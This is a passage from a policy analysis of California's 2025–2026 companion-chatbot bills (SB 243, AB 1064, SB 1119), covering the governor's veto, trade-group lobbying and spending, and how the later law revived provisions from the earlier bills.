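The timing of the op-ed is the best evidence that Kovacevich meant what he wrote. A week earlier, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243* (2025) described a bill with independent audits, limits on addictive design and a private right of action. A group that wanted only an ineffective alternative would have had good reason to wait until the bill was weakened, unless it already expected that to happen. The Chamber had also treated the two bills differently since April, when it formally opposed AB 1064 but was not listed as an opponent of SB 243. In 2024 it had argued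 that California should regulate harmful applications of AI instead of the underlying models, and SB 243 broadly fits that view because it regulates companies that offer a particular kind of chatbot.

The argument that Kovacevich's support for SB 243 was tactical rests mainly on how he used the bill. He spent most of the op-ed attacking AB 1064 and told lawmakers they had "two paths forward," although they could pass both bills and did. He didn't mention the audits or the private right of action, the provisions his industry disliked most. The group was not on the final list of supporters, though registering support would have been easy. Lima-Strong, writing almost three weeks after the amendments, reports no complaint from the group about the loss of a safeguard that its chief executive had just recommended to the public.

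A milder law can also help an industry resist a stricter one later. In a January 2026 letter, TechNet, joined by CalChamber and CCIA, opposed SB 300, a bill to tighten SB 243, arguing in part that the state had not yet fully implemented or enforced the existing law (TechNet, 2026). TechNet had not wanted SB 243, but it could now cite the law as a reason to wait. The letter is not evidence of the Chamber's motives, but it shows why a trade group might see value in a bill it would not have chosen.

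The two explanations are compatible, since a trade group can sincerely prefer disclosure rules to a ban and also promote them because a ban is close to passing. But the evidence doesn't show that the Chamber was strongly committed to SB 243's protections. It preferred the bill to AB 1064, but there is little sign that it worked to keep the safeguards Kovacevich had praised.

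## What happened to the bills, and did the lobbying matter?

Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, the outcome Kovacevich had argued for. Newsom's reasons resembled the industry's arguments, but were closer to CCIA's than to Kovacevich's. The evidence that lobbying changed the text of the bills is stronger than the evidence that it caused the veto, and little of it points to the Chamber of Progress in particular. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which is much stricter than SB 243 and brought back several ideas from the 2025 bills, but not AB 1064's ban.

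### The votes and the veto

AB 1064 passed the Senate 31–6 and its final Assembly vote 60–8, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). In June, 12 Assembly members had voted against it. Three of them, including Kate Sanchez, who later coauthored SB 1119, switched sides after Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill. SB 243 also passed both houses with votes from both parties.

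AB 1064's final margins were larger than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature let the veto stand.

Newsom signed SB 243 as part of a package of child safety bills listed in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). He vetoed AB 1064 hours later, Newsday reported. In his veto message, he called the conduct it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He also argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely and check its output for bias and misinformation, and that the state could not prepare them "by preventing their use of these tools altogether." He promised to work with the legislature on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

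Newsom's veto message presented SB 243 as the protection children would have without AB 1064, but it made the law sound stronger than it is. He wrote that SB 243 requires operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for minors. The law requires only reasonable measures, and only for users the operator knows are minors. Those measures cover explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, but not much of the sexual role play that happens in text.

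### Whose arguments did Newsom use?

Tech Policy Press reported that the veto message echoed criticisms from TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress. In general terms it did, since all three groups had called the bill too broad and Kovacevich had warned, as Newsom later did, that students would lose useful tools.

The details match less well. Much of Kovacevich's op-ed was about AI that does not hold conversations, such as medical monitors. Newsom mentioned none of these tools, and the final bill no longer covered most of them.

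CCIA came closer, making essentially the same two arguments that Newsom gave for his veto. On September 9, CCIA said in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) that AB 1064 would "effectively create a prohibition" on any chatbot that children could potentially access. Ten days later, CCIA (2025) and its four partners warned in their veto request that teachers would be less able to show students how to use AI and how not to.

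Even so, Newsom may not have taken them from CCIA. Anyone reading the "foreseeably capable" test could have worried that no general-purpose chatbot would pass it, and his staff may have reached that conclusion on their own.

### Reactions

Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech." She told Axios that the bill would still have allowed educational tools, and that she was open to talks with his administration about a new bill.

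Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Steyer said Newsom had "clearly" been under tremendous pressure. His colleague Danny Weiss sounded less certain about what decided the outcome, telling Axios that the group needed to better understand the governor's concerns.

TechNet and the startup coalition, the American Innovators Network, both thanked Newsom for the veto. The American Innovators Network (2025) said the bill's "broad and ambiguous language" risked serious unintended consequences. Both groups had also objected to SB 243, so neither got everything it wanted. The Chamber of Progress had more reason to be satisfied, but neither Axios nor Tech Policy Press quoted a reaction from it.

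### What the groups spent

Lima-Strong compiled lobbying totals from state filings and advertising figures from Meta's public library of political ads.

| Organization | California lobbying, January to June 2025 | Facebook and Instagram ads reported by late September |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | None reported |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | Roughly $10,000, on more than a dozen ads against AB 1064 |
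| CCIA | $60,000 | None reported |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Over $50,000, on more than 90 ads about California politics, over two dozen of them against AB 1064 |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 | None reported |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | None reported |

The Chamber was one of the two biggest spenders among these groups, with about twice the lobbying total of AB 1064's sponsor. But the filings cover all of each group's lobbying of the legislature and don't divide the money by bill. The totals also stop on June 30, before the op-ed, the September amendments and the final votes. Lima-Strong expected lobbying to have peaked in the third quarter, but those filings were not yet public when he wrote. Bauer-Kahan told him that one opponent, which she did not name, had hired new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

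Individual companies spent far more. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a republished CalMatters analysis, found that Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials in 2025 and Google more than $3.5 million. Anthropic spent over $200,000 and OpenAI over $155,000. Meta also gave $1,245,000 to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Governor Newsom. His spokesperson said such payments do not influence the governor's decisions.

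Common Sense Media's "multimillion-dollar" description is plausible if it includes the companies' own lobbying. The lobbying totals cover the whole year and every issue, so they don't show how much anyone spent to defeat AB 1064, but they suggest that the Chamber's budget was a small part of the industry's effort in Sacramento.

### Where lobbying left a mark

The clearest signs of influence are in the bills. Legislative staff wrote that the Senate's amendments to AB 1064 removed several provisions and uses of AI that had "raised opposition concerns." The clause on biometric data fits that description, and Bauer-Kahan removed it nine days after Kovacevich criticized it in his op-ed. This is probably the best evidence that the Chamber changed something, but it is circumstantial. The staff did not credit any particular group, other opponents also wanted a narrower bill, and the CCIA coalition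 says it offered amendments throughout the session.

In a 2026 letter opposing SB 1119, TechNet wrote that the legislature had removed SB 243's audits "following industry engagement" about their costs and the risk of exposing companies' confidential information. As a trade group, TechNet has reasons to exaggerate its success, but its account fits the coalition's objections at the time. It doesn't support the claim that the Chamber had influence, since Kovacevich had publicly praised the bill while it still required audits.

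The veto is harder to explain. Newsom's office was consulted on the late amendments to SB 243, so he helped shape the milder bill before choosing it over AB 1064. Lima-Strong's report does not say the Chamber took part in those talks. The startup coalition's advertisements featured Kovacevich's argument, which suggests that other opponents found it useful but does not show that it persuaded the governor.

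Newsom may also have been worried about the economy. In *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025), a Los Angeles Times report, activists said that tech companies' threats to leave California appeared to have worked. In its veto request, CCIA estimated that if 2,000 AI jobs moved out of state, California would lose up to $44 million a year in tax revenue from those employees. Its worst case, a loss of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year by the end of the decade, assumes that California would miss out on most of AI's economic benefits. It is hard to believe that a bill about minors' access to companion chatbots would have that effect. The smaller estimate is simple arithmetic, but CCIA gave no evidence that 2,000 jobs would leave. Newsom did not mention jobs or taxes in his veto message, although a governor need not list every reason for a veto.

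On the other side, nearly 70 organizations urged Newsom to sign the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support*. Attorney General Rob Bonta also backed it. Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had appeared on a panel with Bauer-Kahan in August and called regulation in this area "essential."

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so industry opposition as a whole likely had some effect. A CalMatters review of the year, carried by Jefferson Public Radio (2025), likewise described California's new tech laws as "often in watered down form." But the Chamber's own contribution to the veto was probably small. Had it stayed silent, Newsom would still have heard much the same case from CCIA, TechNet, CalChamber and the American Innovators Network, and he had vetoed SB 1047 the year before amid concerns about innovation.

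### The second attempt

Within three months, in January 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee took up SB 300, which would have tightened SB 243. According to the committee, the bill went further on sexual content by covering chatbots that help minors exchange explicit material as well as those that produce it. SB 300 had evidently not become law by July, when legislative staff still described SB 243's original rules as existing law.

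Meanwhile, Common Sense Media had joined OpenAI in sponsoring a ballot measure that would have let voters enact chatbot rules directly. The partnership was unexpected because the Raine family was suing OpenAI, and Common Sense Media had cited Adam Raine's death when arguing for AB 1064. The measure covered age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy and audits. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to its terms and to OpenAI's role in writing them. One of them, Children Now, said the measure had "numerous loopholes." The sponsors put it on hold.

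The legislature then worked on two parallel bills, Padilla's SB 1119 and AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) says both bills sought to build on the ballot measure's framework. OpenAI had therefore helped draft the starting point for the law, a more direct influence than any the record shows for the Chamber of Progress in 2025.

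By the final vote in late August, Padilla, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan were presenting SB 1119 as their joint bill in *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed the bill, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026.

### What SB 1119 kept from AB 1064

The signed law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). This closes SB 243's loophole for companies that never ask users their age. The law also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

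Assembly committee staff described the rest of the scheme in their July analysis of the bill's June 25 version. Legislators amended the bill again before passing it, so some details of the final law may differ.

| | AB 1064, final version | SB 1119, June 25 version |
|---|---|---|
| Access for minors | Only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harmful conduct | Allowed, with measures to prevent listed harmful conduct |
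| Chatbots covered | Those with all three relationship features | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs, as in SB 243 |
| Flattery | Could not put validation ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety | Could not flatter to boost engagement so much that it impaired the child's choices |
| Mental health | No therapy without professional supervision | No attempts to diagnose or treat, unless federal law regulated the chatbot |
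| Memory of past conversations | No separate limit | Off unless a parent consented |
| Time limits | None | One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changed them |
| Risk assessments and audits | None | Both required, with independent audits every year |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 if negligent or $15,000 if intentional, per violation and per child |
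| Private lawsuits | For actual harm, with punitive damages possible | Same |

SB 1119 kept much of AB 1064's list of harmful conduct and its right to sue. It also revived the risk assessments and audits from the April 2025 version of AB 1064. Audits had also been in SB 243. SB 1119 addressed Newsom's main objection by dropping the rule that kept a chatbot away from minors altogether unless it passed the "foreseeably capable" test.

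SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which is arguably broader than the one in the bill Newsom vetoed, and TechNet complained that it covered general-purpose AI. Under the bill, a company with an imperfect chatbot could still offer it to teenagers, but it would have to restrict how they used it and could face penalties if its safeguards fell short.

The rule on flattery also improved. Under AB 1064, telling a seven-year-old that Santa was real might have been a violation. SB 1119's test was whether the chatbot was flattering the child to keep the conversation going in a way likely to impair the child's judgment. A coalition led by CalChamber still called this test subjective.

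### Who backed SB 1119

Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles Unified School District were among the registered supporters of the bill in July. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, and the American Innovators Network objected that audits and annual risk assessments would cost startups too much. The opponents' tone was milder than in 2025. In April, the coalition led by CalChamber wrote that it appreciated the bill's "general approach" (*CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119*, 2026).

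TechNet mainly complained that companies were still adjusting to SB 243 and would now face overlapping rules, such as two sets of reminders for minors. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that the final law amended the section of SB 243 that contains those reminders, so the complaint may have had some effect.

OpenAI took part in negotiations over the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as a change in the company's approach to state regulation. OpenAI was a member of TechNet as of October 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* names it as a partner of the Chamber of Progress. A company can evidently negotiate over a bill while its trade association still opposes it, so OpenAI's role is weak evidence of the Chamber's position.

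The Chamber's position on SB 1119 is unclear. The July analysis doesn't list it as a supporter or an opponent, although it had formally opposed AB 1064 from the first hearing. It may have been neutral, sought changes privately or left the bill to other groups. Its positions on SB 300, AB 2023 and the ballot measure are also unclear.
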